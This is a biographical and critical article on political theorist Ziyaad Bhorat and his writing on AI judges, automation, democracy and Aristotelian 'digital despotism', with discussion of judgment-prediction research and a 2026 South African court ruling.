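# Ziyaad Bhorat: career and writing on AI and automation

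## Education, fellowships and early career

Ziyaad Bhorat is a South African political theorist who writes about automation, artificial intelligence (AI) and democratic government. He is a vice president at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser. His training is in political theory, the branch of political science that studies ideas such as freedom, rule and justice, often through historical texts. None of his listed degrees is in computer science. He came to automation with an older question about who commands and who obeys. In *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (2023), he cites Aristotle's remark in the *Politics* that masters would need no slaves if tools could do their work by themselves. Bhorat takes this as an early sign of the unease people still feel about self-acting tools.

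### Automation and automated decision-making

Automation means having a machine or program carry out a task by set instructions, without a person directing each step. Scholars disagree about how much of the person's work it must replace. Bhorat cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who describe machines and computers substituting for human labour, and the sociologist Aaron Benanav, who reserves the term for techniques that replace that labour fully. Bhorat's own definition is wider and covers any "substitution or augmentation of human work" by artificial tools that can act by themselves to complete a task. This excludes a hammer, which needs someone to swing it. Because the definition includes augmentation, it covers a program that only advises a person, which Benanav's would not.

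The difference matters for automated decision-making, the use of software to make, or largely settle, decisions about people, such as bail, hiring or benefits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing. If an employer has a program rank job applicants and then picks someone from the top of the list, on a literal reading the European clause does not apply, because a person made the choice. On Bhorat's definition the hiring is still partly automated, and his worries about automation still apply.

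Bhorat also holds that automation had to come before AI. Harvard Kennedy School calls automation an "underexamined precondition" for such technologies in its profile of him. He gives the historical reason in *How to democratize automation*, a commentary for the Washington think tank Brookings. In the twentieth century, American engineers began to turn blueprints into coded instructions on cards and magnetic tape, which drove factory machines directly. Bhorat argues that this work contributed to the infrastructure on which machine learning now rests, which allows him to treat factory automation and AI as parts of one subject.

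### Cape Town and Oxford

Most of the public information about Bhorat's career comes from short institutional profiles, and he probably wrote the two fullest himself. The Berggruen Institute's *Ziyaad Bhorat* and the Harvard profile share whole sentences, including one saying that his publications range "from Aristotle to AI judges". Both also use "moreover" in mid-sentence, a slightly unusual habit that recurs throughout his academic papers. The two profiles therefore count as one source. They are good enough evidence for his degrees and posts, which the universities could confirm, and for the interests he wished to be known by, but they don't explain why he moved from one field to the next.

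Bhorat won a Rhodes Scholarship to study at the University of Oxford from 2012. The Rhodes Trust announced that year's southern African scholars on 14 December 2011, in a statement that the South African news site Politicsweb published as *Trust names 10 successful candidates who'll study at Oxford University in 2012*. The Trust was then choosing about 90 scholars a year worldwide. It reserved some of the southern African places for former pupils of four schools, and Bhorat received the one for Diocesan College in Cape Town.

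He had just finished a Bachelor of Business Science with first-class honours at the University of Cape Town, which he had entered on a Vice Chancellor's Scholarship. Later profiles give the degree as "Economics with Law". According to the Trust, he was the first, and at that point only, student to complete the law and economics majors concurrently within the Business Science programme. In 2010 he was elected Transformation Officer of the Law Students' Council ("transformation" is the usual South African term for undoing the exclusions that apartheid left in institutions). He also worked with the Constitutional Literacy and Service Initiative, taking constitutional law lessons to schools in disadvantaged communities around the Western Cape.

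The Trust's 2011 account of Bhorat mentions law repeatedly but never technology. When he later wrote about whether a machine could replace a judge, he had a legal education, which the fellowship profiles cover in two bracketed words.

According to the Politicsweb announcement, he planned to read for a two-year MPhil in Economics at Oxford, but he did not follow that plan. The Berggruen and Harvard profiles don't mention the MPhil and instead list two other Oxford degrees, an M.Sc. in African Studies and an M.B.A. Both are one-year courses, so together they would fill the two years he had expected to spend there, roughly 2012 to 2014. These dates are inferred, because the profiles don't give years for either degree.

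They also do not explain why Bhorat switched from economics to African Studies. The South African selection panels asked for scholars "committed to working for the benefit of Africa", but this does not seem to explain the switch, because they asked it of every candidate and chose Bhorat when he was proposing to study economics.

### Media work and the doctorate at UCLA

Bhorat's years after Oxford are the least documented. He worked in the media and telecoms industries, and his consulting clients included The Walt Disney Company. The profiles name no other clients and don't date or describe the Disney work. It may have come between Oxford and his doctorate, or overlapped with the doctorate, and there is no evidence that it concerned automation.

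In 2017, the British political website openDemocracy published Bhorat's essay *Do we still need human judges in the age of Artificial Intelligence?*, which a blog reposted under the date 10 August that year. The author line described him as a "media and entertainment junkie, technology futurist, and social justice advocate" living in Santa Monica, California. It mentioned the Rhodes Scholarship but not the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he later took his doctorate.

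By August 2017, Bhorat was in the Los Angeles area and had published on AI and the law. He was introducing himself to readers as a media and technology person and mentioned no academic post. This suggests he may not yet have enrolled in his doctorate, and autumn 2017 to 2022 would be an ordinary length for an American doctorate in political science. But the introduction was plainly meant to be light, and a new graduate student might well have left out his department.

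Bhorat earned an M.A. and then, in 2022, a Ph.D. from UCLA, both in political science. The Berggruen Institute wrote that the doctorate "will be completed in 2022". Brookings, in the author line of his commentary, called him a current PhD candidate in political theory and an incoming fellow at Harvard. He had the degree by the time Harvard Kennedy School posted its profile. The Berggruen biography is presumably the oldest of the three, since it does not mention Harvard. The Brookings commentary must date from around 2022, because Bhorat cites robot figures for 2021 in it and was still a candidate when it appeared.

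Both fellowship profiles describe him as a faculty lecturer on technology and politics for EquiTech Futures, an educational organisation, so he was already teaching there before he finished at UCLA. Only the Harvard profile mentions that he had been a visiting scholar in Paris at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Either the visit came late in his doctorate or he left it out of the earlier profile.

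The profiles omit the title and argument of Bhorat's dissertation and the names of the committee that examined it. Its field was political theory, judging by his Brookings author line, and he described his research in those years as drawing on the history of political thought. The dissertation may have been about Aristotle, since Bhorat published a long article on Aristotle in 2023, *Digital Despotism and Aristotle on the Despotic Master–Slave Relation*, but nothing yet confirms this. His acknowledgements in the article begin with Giulia Sissa, whose work on Aristotle's moral psychology he also cites. He thanks Sissa and four others for comments on the article but does not name a supervisor, and he credits his fellowship institutions for research support.

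### The Berggruen and Carr fellowships

In 2022–2023, Bhorat held the USC Berggruen Fellowship, which the University of Southern California (USC) offers with the Berggruen Institute. At USC, he belonged to the Center for Science, Technology, and Public Life, part of the Dornsife college of arts and sciences. The Berggruen Institute is a Los Angeles think tank that the investor Nicolas Berggruen founded in 2010. It supports research on how political and philosophical ideas should respond to large social and technological changes, and it publishes the magazine *Noema*.

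According to the Berggruen Institute, the fellowship was to support projects on the classical foundations and implications of "a new despotism" at a time of rising digital authoritarianism. Bhorat proposed to use the classical idea of despotism to understand digital authoritarianism, which is the use of digital technology by authoritarian governments to watch, repress and manipulate populations. In Aristotle's Greek, a *despotēs* is a master of slaves, and despotic rule is the kind a master exercises over them, for his own benefit and only incidentally for theirs.

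Bhorat did the work described in his profile, as his published article on Aristotle confirms. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* received the article on 23 February 2023, within the fellowship year, accepted it that October and published it in December. In the funding note, Bhorat names both the Berggruen Institute and the USC center, and he gives USC as his affiliation. In the article, he changed the proposal's "new despotism" to "digital despotism", his term for the linked risks that digital technology will weaken people's ownership, independence and judgment and leave them open to authoritarian rule.

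Bhorat was also a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy at Harvard Kennedy School. He was still an "incoming" fellow when Brookings published his commentary. The appointment overlapped with his USC fellowship, since Harvard Kennedy School described him as "concurrent" USC Berggruen Fellow for 2022–2023. It is unclear when the Harvard fellowship ended. The title page of his Carr Center discussion paper about a right to freedom from automated systems, dated 2 October 2023, still lists him as a fellow, some months after an academic-year fellowship would normally have finished. The Center may have extended the appointment, or let him publish under the title he held while writing the paper.

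If the two profiles reflect his applications, his description of his interests shifted slightly between them. In the Berggruen text he researches "automated technologies and democratic governance", and AI appears only in the phrase about AI judges. The Harvard text keeps the wording on democratic governance and adds the claim that automation is a precondition for AI. An applicant for a fellowship in technology and human rights would have good reason to emphasize AI, so the addition is weak evidence that his thinking had changed. It is the earliest statement in these profiles of a link between automation and AI that his later work relies on.

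Bhorat's two fellowships contributed to the same writing, so it would be artificial to assign some of his ideas to one and some to the other. In the discussion paper, which Harvard published, he thanks the Carr Center's community for comments, and also thanks the Berggruen Institute, the USC center and a USC research group called Media As SocioTechnical Systems. He adds that an early version of the research had appeared in *Noema*, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles, which was paying for his other fellowship.

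Bhorat remained involved in business after his doctorate. Melomed, a South African hospital group, lists him as a non-executive director and as the founder of Melo Avenue Capital, which makes long-term investments in private companies. The Mozilla Foundation's profile, *Ziyaad Bhorat*, also lists service on philanthropic and corporate boards. It summarizes his education as the Rhodes Scholarship, a PhD from UCLA and "graduate degrees from Oxford", with no mention of political theory.

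## The 2017 essay on whether AI could replace judges

In *Do we still need human judges in the age of Artificial Intelligence?*, Bhorat argues largely from theories of law, although the essay's author line left out his legal training. openDemocracy's copy no longer shows a date, so the blog repost of 10 August 2017 is the best evidence of when the essay appeared.

Bhorat observes that legal technology had so far served lawyers, with programs for research, contract review and finding evidence. He asks whether it could also do the work of a judge. An AI judge would decide legal cases, rather than only help a human judge. Bhorat does not distinguish between AI judges and AI that helps judges as carefully as his question requires.

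### Algorithms, learning machines and two worries

Bhorat first separates algorithms from AI. He defines an algorithm simply as a self-contained set of instructions. Some courts already used algorithms. In New Jersey, a program called the Public Safety Assessment estimated the risk of granting a defendant bail, and a judge then decided whether to grant it. AI includes machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and applies them to new data without a programmer writing each rule. Bhorat distinguishes AI by the fact that it "can behave in surprising and unintended ways" as it learns.

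This distinction is weaker than his argument needs. Machine-learning programs are also algorithms, and many stop learning after training. The program he later offers as an AI judge is one of these. Once trained, it adds up fixed weights for words and phrases, so the same text always produces the same answer. His description better fits Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that became racist and anti-Semitic within a day of talking to people on Twitter. Bhorat uses Tay to argue that bias is harder to remove from AI than from fixed instructions.

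Bhorat's other worry is autonomy. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued against replacing people in positions of respect and care, including judges, because he thought it would threaten human dignity and leave people alienated. Bhorat then gives the counter-argument that human judges are already biased and that AI could help correct them. But this addresses only the worry about bias. Weizenbaum's objection would apply even to an unbiased machine, because it concerns how a court should treat the person in front of it. Bhorat does not answer that objection in the 2017 essay. He defended people's ability to make their own decisions at more length in his later papers.

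Later research on bail supports both sides of the argument about bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, includes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges struggled especially with high-risk defendants. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did at reducing crime, which suggests that their decisions contained a good deal of noise. The review also covers a 2025 comparison between judges deciding alone and the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, which Bhorat had presented as a way to make judges more objective. The tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did, wrongly marked more of them as likely to reoffend, and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail.

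He also takes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a sign of public suspicion. He quotes its right concerning "solely" automated decisions and writes as if concern about AI judges had led the Union to adopt the regulation. That overstates the link, because the regulation is a general law on personal data and European law had contained a similar right since 1995. The right also has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a parliament might be able to create an automated small-claims court by statute. The word "solely" still matters for what Bhorat goes on to propose, because the right would cover a program that replaced a judge but perhaps not one that drafted every judgment for a human to sign.

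### Which theories of law a machine could follow

Bhorat argues that whether an AI judge could do "what human judges claim to do" depends on what the judge believes law is.

Bhorat begins with positivists, who separate law from morality. The British legal theorist H. L. A. Hart divided a legal system into primary rules, which give people rights and duties (the ban on murder, for instance), and secondary rules, by which officials recognise, change and apply the primary ones. Bhorat thinks that programmers could encode both kinds and use deep learning to recognise which precedents and constitutional provisions bear on a case. He makes a similar argument about originalism, the American judge Antonin Scalia's view that a legal text means what reasonable people would have understood by it when it was adopted. Because that meaning depends on past usage, natural language processing might be able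 to identify it. A machine might also apply either method more consistently than a person, and Bhorat quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that consistency is "the rarest of all human qualities".

Hart is an awkward example, however, because he held that general words have an open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but someone has to decide whether it covers a child's toy car. Hart thought that judges exercise discretion in such cases. A machine that contained every rule in the system would still have to make that choice. Originalism suits Bhorat's purpose better because its question is at least a historical one, though originalists often disagree about the answer.

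Bhorat says things get "trickier" with judges who bring morality into the law. Some natural law theorists trace morality to God or nature, and he doubts that anyone could easily turn either into a working method for deciding cases. A learning machine might also develop its own line of interpretation, which he calls *lex artificialis*, or artificial law. The American theorist Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should interpret the law in its morally best light. For this approach, Bhorat would let AI survey the whole body of law while humans choose the interpretation they consider morally superior.

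A later experiment lends this division some support. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The model was therefore somewhat formalist, as Bhorat expected of a machine, although no one had programmed Hart's rules into it. The American bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes Posner and Saran's view that human judges' apparent weakness is "actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome.

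Bhorat concludes from this survey that if ethics and morality matter in law, people ought to decide the moral questions. He writes that AI "may assist or replace humans in lower courts", but that the highest courts of any legal system should keep human judges as "final arbiters". The "may" could be a forecast or a permission, and only the clause about the highest courts is clearly a recommendation.

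### The Strasbourg prediction study

Bhorat's main evidence that a machine could do a judge's job was what he calls an "AI judge", developed by computer scientists at University College London. It gave the same verdict as the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg in 79% of 584 cases. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) presented it more modestly, as a possible "assisting tool" for lawyers and judges. In January 2017, months before Bhorat's essay, UK Human Rights Blog's *Computer algorithm predicts most Strasbourg judgments* quoted the project's leader, Nikolaos Aletras, as saying that the team "don't see AI replacing judges or lawyers".

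The program predicted whether a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The cases concerned torture and degrading treatment (250), fair trial (80), and private and family life (254). For each article the researchers chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would have been right half the time. They broke the text into runs of one to four words, kept the 2,000 most frequent, and grouped those that occurred in similar contexts into 30 topics. A standard classifier then learned how strongly each run or topic counted for or against a violation. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every case.

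Aletras and colleagues could not get the applications or the parties' briefs, so they used only the Court's published judgments, after removing the part that announces the outcome. The most useful section was "Circumstances", the Court's account of the facts. The researchers acknowledged that the people who wrote this account were also explaining a decision and might have shaped the account to fit it. They argued that the problem was limited, partly because the Court usually defers to national courts on the facts and the parties seldom dispute them by the time a case reaches the Court.

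Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, were unconvinced and compared the exercise to "predicting" whether a judge had eaten cereal from a nutritional report on the judge's breakfast. A real forecast would have to use documents that existed before the judgment.

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues later tried that in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), using the summaries that the Court publishes for some pending cases, often years before it rules. They also noted that the 2016 study had left some of the Court's arguments referring to the outcome in the input, which made its results look too good. An earlier model that corrected this flaw averaged 75% over nine articles, so it may not have mattered very much. The timing of the documents mattered far more. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*,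 report that the best 2021 model had an F1 score of 0.92 when it used facts from final judgments and 0.64 when it used the earlier summaries. (F1 penalises both missed violations and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.) They found that only 12 of the 171 papers they reviewed on predicting court decisions had data suitable for real prediction.

Bhorat could not have read these critics in 2017, but Aletras and colleagues had included the main caveat in the original paper. They also warned about a second finding that he repeats, that the Court's judgments depended more on non-legal facts than on legal arguments. The program scored 62% on the legal sections and 76% on the circumstances, but 360 of the 584 judgments had no legal section, so the researchers told readers to discount the comparison heavily.

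Matching every verdict would not show that the program was judging, because accuracy in the study means agreement with the Court, which has to decide first. In the 130 or so cases where the two disagreed, the program was wrong by definition, even if the Court had decided badly. If the program replaced the Court, there would be no verdicts for it to match. Medvedeva and colleagues call prediction "a very different task from actual decision-making", since these systems predict outcomes from patterns of words. Most of the program's errors came where cases with similar wording had opposite outcomes, and the losing side in such cases would particularly want to know why it lost.

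A judge's stated reasons give the parties something to challenge, even if human explanations are unreliable too. A legal realist might argue that they are, because judges respond mainly to the facts and find legal reasons afterwards. Pasquale and Cashwell point out that people can question a judge and rebuke one for discrimination, which is much harder with an opaque program.

### Lower courts and higher courts

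Bhorat infers from the Strasbourg result that if AI can decide cases accurately on the facts, human judges could be reserved for higher courts and harder legal questions. The study is poor support for this because the Strasbourg court hears cases that national courts have already tried, and Aletras and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to lower domestic courts. Medvedeva and McBride note that in lower courts the parties generally dispute the facts and the court has to settle them. The Strasbourg program started from a finished account of the facts, so it skipped much of what a trial judge does.

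The moral argument for the split has a gap as well. If moral questions belong to humans, then humans should judge wherever those questions arise. Bhorat puts them in the highest court, which is enough only if moral questions rarely arise in lower courts or if appeals reliably bring them up from there. But a judge deciding bail has to weigh a person's liberty against other people's safety. Most cases also never reach the highest court, and it may not hear those brought to it. In 2015 the Strasbourg Court gave 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications.

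The split is more plausible as a forecast. In *Judge v robot?* (2018), the Australian law professor Sourdin also expected AI to affect smaller civil claims first, with humans perhaps left to hear appeals. But Sourdin noted that many judgments involve discretion, which may require a judge to consider community values and the parties' circumstances. Sourdin also discusses the fear that lawmakers would replace discretionary standards with black-and-white rules that computers can apply more easily. Lower courts would then look suitable for machines because the law had become cruder. Given Bhorat's own premises, it would make more sense to divide the work by the kind of question at every level of court.

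### A South African judgment in 2026

In July 2026 a judge in South Africa, Bhorat's home country, considered what would follow if a machine had decided a case. The High Court case, *FJL v TGO* (2026), concerned a divorced father who wanted to move his two children from their private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge had ruled against him in a judgment that contained wrong citations, misattributed quotations and one case that did not exist. All three judges who heard the appeal upheld the order, but two of them declined to discuss AI.

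The third, Judge Opperman, wrote separately. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Opperman would have held that the father's rights under section 34 of the Constitution had been infringed if "the true decision maker was a machine". That section gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing of legal disputes before a court or, where appropriate, another independent and impartial tribunal. Opperman accepted that judges may use AI for research, summaries and drafting if they check the output and remain responsible for the judgment. Opperman searched British, Canadian, Australian and American cases and found none in which a judge had expressly delegated the decision itself to generative AI.

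According to Webber Wentzel's commentary *The right to a human judge*, no South African judge appears to have said before that letting a machine decide a case would breach the Constitution. Opperman's view does not bind other courts, because the court did not need it to decide the case. If later courts adopt it, Bhorat's lower-court judges could use AI but could not be replaced by it, since section 34 makes no exception for lower courts. The dispute is also a counterexample to his split between lower and higher courts, because from the first hearing it required a judgment about what was best for two children. Opperman considered their friendships, their wishes and the prospect of lessons in Afrikaans, a language they had never been taught in.

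Bhorat had also predicted that growing reliance on AI might "blur the line between human and AI judging". *FJL v TGO* suggests he was right, since even a list of errors that both sides accepted could not establish who or what had done the reasoning. Webber Wentzel explains that South African law keeps judicial deliberation confidential, so a litigant has little way to prove that a machine made the decision. According to press reports the firm cites, the South African judiciary's draft AI policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document and name the tool.

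## Papers on automation and democracy, 2022 to 2023

After asking in 2017 whether a machine could do a judge's work, Bhorat wrote papers during his fellowship years on how automation affects the people who live and work under it, and whether it makes them easier to govern badly.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

In his Brookings commentary, from around 2022, Bhorat argues that advancing automation is contributing to the retreat of democracy. His evidence is a 2018 study in which Oxford economists found that the American districts most affected by automation were more likely to give Donald Trump a higher share of the vote in 2016. This is weak support, because a district's voting pattern does not show what its individual voters were anxious about, and voting for a candidate in a free election is not in itself a preference for authoritarian rule.

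Bhorat has a better argument from history, taken from David Noble's work on how American factories automated their machine tools. Numerical control drove machines from coded cards and tape, which let a firm do without a machinist who knew how to make the part. In the rival method, record-playback, a machinist made the part by hand while a tape recorded the movements, and playing the tape repeated them. According to Noble, record-playback lost because powerful people preferred central control, not because it cost more.

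Bhorat concludes that numerical control has a "baked in" tendency towards command, which should worry democracies. But he mentions that the Soviet Union gave the technology priority in its plan for 1966–1970, about a decade after the American air force began stockpiling the machines. If a democracy and a one-party state could both adopt it without changing their systems of government, its effect on government can't have been very direct. Record-playback is also worse for workers than he implies. Once the machinist has made the tape, the firm can keep it and dismiss the machinist, as happens in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952).

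Bhorat sees low-code software, which lets people build programs with little or no programming, as the modern equivalent of record-playback. Shopify, for instance, lets a merchant set up an online shop. He wants governments to invest in such tools and to buy them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Harnessing Grassroots Automation* recommends that businesses let staff build their own automations, partly because there are too few professional programmers. The "citizen developers" in this literature are employees. Bhorat hopes that they will also become more active citizens, but he does not explain how. His main example of public investment, Estonia, doesn't show how either, because Estonians who vote online use a system that the state built. Since 2025, AI coding agents have also weakened the premise that non-programmers need simplified tools, because people can now describe a program in ordinary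 language and have an agent write the code.

He also proposes teaching digital skills more widely, citing a figure that just over 30% of Americans had few or none. He would add these skills to school standards, as Finland does with coding across early education, and widen tax credits for retraining workers. He adds that when American firms automate and bring production home, wages may fall in the countries that used to supply the labour, so he asks for stronger international labour protections.

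Bhorat expects the objection that regulation would make the United States less competitive. He replies that the country could lose its democracy if it leaves automation unchecked, and that it should not copy authoritarian states to beat them. This reply would persuade only readers who already accept that automation threatens democracy. He could more easily have replied that most of his proposals are for spending on tools and training, which might well make the country more competitive.

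### A right to freedom from automated systems

Bhorat next asked when people should be able to refuse automation, first in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, for the magazine *Noema*, and then at greater length in the Carr Center discussion paper of October 2023. He proposes a right to alternatives or leverage that protect people's ability to work, to know the source of content, and to decide for themselves. This right would not dismantle existing technology, and states would not have to enforce it at first. The Carr Center issues such papers without formal review, to encourage debate.

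Bhorat describes how the South African supermarket chain Pick n Pay tried self-checkout tills in 2016 and dropped the trial after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. He doubts that South Africa missed much, because self-checkout brings shops new problems with theft and maintenance and leaves customers doing the work. The example shows what he means by leverage, but the cashiers got theirs from a powerful union, and he acknowledges that workers without one can demand very little. That is presumably why he would require firms, or at least pay them, to exhaust every way of saving jobs and wages when they automate.

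Bhorat is also concerned about workers who keep their jobs but lose their skills. Pilots can get worse at the mental tasks that automated equipment usually does for them, and then have to do those tasks when the equipment fails. Doctors may give a program's recommendation more weight than other evidence. He also cites Rousseau's claim that people at the Cape could see ships as far off with the naked eye as the Dutch could with spyglasses. This is weaker evidence than the example of the pilots, because Rousseau never went to the Cape.

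Bhorat illustrates the ability to know the source of content with an AI-generated picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The entrant had disclosed using the image generator Midjourney, which became part of the case for letting the award stand. Bhorat compares labels on AI content to nutrition labels on food. He cites the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, which would require people to label realistic fake images, audio and video. These demands are reasonable, but labels help people avoid automated content only where they have an alternative.

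Bhorat is happy for software to renew driving licences, but he objects to American agencies' use of predictive programs in welfare, homelessness and child protection, as described by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. He wants people to have a human alternative and a way to challenge the result. He also argues that people learn good judgment by exercising it, so citizens will get less practice if a society automates moral and political decisions.

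Bhorat wants people to keep "the final say" in decisions that affect them, but a welfare claimant never had the final say, because an official made the decision. Replacing the program with an official may give the claimant a fairer hearing, and it gives the official more practice in judgment, but the claimant is still subject to someone else's decision.

Bhorat bases the right partly on the long history of anxiety about automation, from Aristotle through the Luddites to Marx. Bassett and Roberts (2019) also find this anxiety recurring, in the 1950s, the 1960s and today, but they treat it as a cycle. The anxiety could recur because people keep having to defend something valuable or because they keep raising a false alarm, and its long history doesn't show which. Bhorat's stronger argument is that the abilities themselves matter and that human rights law already protects some of them, for example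 through the right to work.

Bhorat ends with practical steps, asking for labelling standards, retraining, opt-outs and support for communities with little access to technology. None of these is a ban, although the name of the right suggests prohibitions. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, criticises lawmakers for concentrating on bans and neglecting standards, public investment and incentives to develop good practice, and could accept much of what Bhorat proposes.

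### Five kinds of dispossession

The sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer had used "digital despotism" for a regime in which employers control workers through computers, machinery and wearable devices. In his article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Bhorat wanted to describe what happens to the individual as well. He drew on Aristotle's account in the *Politics* of people who are supposedly slaves by nature, and found five ways in which such a person is dispossessed. He calls three of them ontological, because they concern what a person is, and two cognitive. The article was probably not his first publication on Aristotle, since his Berggruen Institute profile already listed Aristotle among his published topics in 2022.

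Bhorat first considers ownership. Aristotle's slave is property and so has no real capacity to own things. Bhorat observes that we are much more likely to own our hand tools than our digital ones. Unlike someone who buys a hammer, someone who buys an app-controlled toaster still depends on whoever owns the software and the network. Bhorat calls this a "feudal model" of property, a term from the legal scholar Joshua Fairfield. The comparison with feudalism is disputed. *Digital despotism or platform capitalism?* (2026) criticizes the wider "techno-feudalism" theory, which likens platforms' dealings with their users to rent and tribute.

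The next loss concerns use. Aristotle's slave is a body for someone else to use, while the master needs to know only how to give orders. Bhorat finds a similar division between a few software engineers, who can shape a platform, and people who can only browse or read email. The inequality is real, but the parallel is weak. Aristotle thought that free men should avoid learning the practical work of slaves, and in a passage that Bhorat cites, he compared the ruler to a flute player and the ruled to a flute maker. On that comparison, the engineer who makes the software is the flute maker, and the company's owners, who may not be able to program, fit the role of master better.

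The slave also lacks independence because he is, in Aristotle's words, a part of the master. Bhorat applies this to the records of people's location, health, preferences and relationships, which companies can buy, sell, edit or delete. His view is close to the republican theory of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if somebody else has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. Bhorat discusses the theory's standard example, also given in *Digital Domination* (2025), of a slave who still acts to please a kindly master who never interferes. He adds to the republican account an interest in what this dependence does to a person's mind.

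On the cognitive side, Aristotle says that natural slaves lack the faculty of deliberation. Bhorat's digital equivalent is choice architecture, the way a designer arranges people's options. He objects to designs that leave no real choice, such as a hiring platform that applicants must use and that dictates what information they must enter, but he has no great objection to a gentle nudge.

Bhorat takes Aristotle to mean that the slave may be able to identify a goal but can't work out how to reach it. That is probably too strong. Heath (2008) argues in *Aristotle on natural slavery* that the slave's lack of reason can't plausibly be unrestricted, and Bhorat notes that Aristotle credited the Persians, whom he thought fit for slavery, with intelligence and technical skill. A narrower reading would also suit Bhorat's argument better, because most people under digital control can work out how to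 do a task but have no part in deciding what it is for.

The last thing lost is a balanced *thumos*, the force of character that includes a readiness to resent insults. People can have too little of it, like the passive users whom media scholar Tung-Hui Hu describes as suffering from "digital lethargy", or too much, like the people behind angry accounts that spread hatred on social media.

### The case of an Amazon warehouse

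Bhorat's most concrete example is the Amazon warehouse, which he takes from research by Alessandro Delfanti. The company's software stores the knowledge of how orders move through the building. It breaks the work into small standard tasks and directs each worker through them, so Amazon can put many people to work quickly. Bhorat uses the case to illustrate the loss of deliberation, because a worker can do this job well without deciding how it should be done.

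Most of Bhorat's other categories also fit Amazon's warehouses. Amazon owns the software, its engineers can change the system while warehouse workers can only follow it, and the company owns any record of a worker's pace. But much of this was true of factories before computers, and Bhorat acknowledges that Marx had already described machines making use of workers.

Force of character is the hardest category to apply. Amazon workers took part in a May Day rally in Manhattan in 2022, so close control of their work evidently had not made all of them passive. An opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams cites internal Amazon plans to replace more than half a million warehouse workers with robots by 2033. If Amazon does this, Aristotle's remark about self-acting tools will describe the warehouse better than his account of slaves, because Amazon will no longer need those workers. The harm would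 then be the loss of work, which Bhorat discusses in the Carr Center paper but does not include among his five dispossessions.

### From users to subjects

Bhorat calls the five losses a syndrome, from the Greek for "running together", because he thinks each makes the others worse. If people gain a share in a platform but lack the skills to use it, the share won't help them much. People whose data others can exploit will find it harder to build up skills or property. He concludes that governments should address the losses together.

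However, doctors call something a syndrome after seeing its symptoms occur together in patients. Bhorat has shown how the losses could reinforce each other, but not that they usually occur in the same people. For example, a skilled programmer who owns plenty of equipment can still spend every evening angry on social media.

He then argues that the syndrome leaves people open to authoritarian rule. In the *Politics*, slavish peoples put up with despots because they can't feel the resentment that a revolt needs, and also judge badly as a group. By analogy, any government, including an elected one, could easily dominate people who had lost the habit of deciding and the will to object. Much of the writing on digital authoritarianism begins with governments that are already authoritarian. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) is closer to Bhorat's argument because it defines digital authoritarianism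 by authoritarian practices in any type of regime and notes their spread to liberal democracies.

The argument is stronger for passivity than for anger. Aristotle thought that peoples with too much spirit were badly governed but stayed fairly free. To connect anger with slavery, Bhorat cites a passage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* about people who live like animals, but the passage concerns a life devoted to pleasure. Online anger may still help an authoritarian leader, perhaps because people tired of conflict will accept a strongman, but that would need a different argument, which Bhorat does not give.

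A larger difference is that Aristotle thinks natural slaves can't deliberate and so should be ruled by someone else, while Bhorat thinks digital technology damages an ability people already have, leaving them open to despotic rule. He relies on the political theorist Jill Frank's reading, in which people can become used to behaving slavishly. This makes his view more humane than Aristotle's and easier to test, because it predicts that digital control changes people over time.

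Bhorat does not test this claim, and he states that he generated and analysed no datasets for the article. The Brookings and Carr Center papers also rely on concepts and other people's findings. Such work can classify risks and suggest how they might combine, but showing that they do would require evidence, for example that people managed by software at work become less willing to oppose a government that oversteps its powers. The article seems to have received no published reply so far.

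### The comparison with slavery

Bhorat anticipates the complaint that he is reading the present into an ancient text. He admits that Athenian slavery and digital platforms are very different and that some presentism is inescapable, but says he is only using despotism as a common principle for analysing both. That is a fair defence of using Aristotle's categories. But Bhorat also says Aristotle gives him a theory of how the condition of individuals affects the type of regime, and such a theory has to be true of modern states as well as Greek cities.

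Like Bhorat, other writers look to Athens. In *Automated Athens*, Kennerly traces such appeals back to Hannah Arendt and the early age of automation. In *Technofascism* (2026), Coeckelbergh instead finds "striking resemblances" between the effects of digital technology and historical fascism. If the same technology can resemble feudalism, fascism and Greek slavery, such resemblances must be fairly easy to find, so they give the argument little support.

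A more serious worry is that talk of digital slavery trivializes actual slavery. Bhorat says that he wants to avoid this and that he is using slavery as an extreme case to warn against. He cites the media theorist Christian Fuchs, who says that a Facebook user is not a slave and contrasts Facebook users with Congolese miners forced to dig minerals for electronics.

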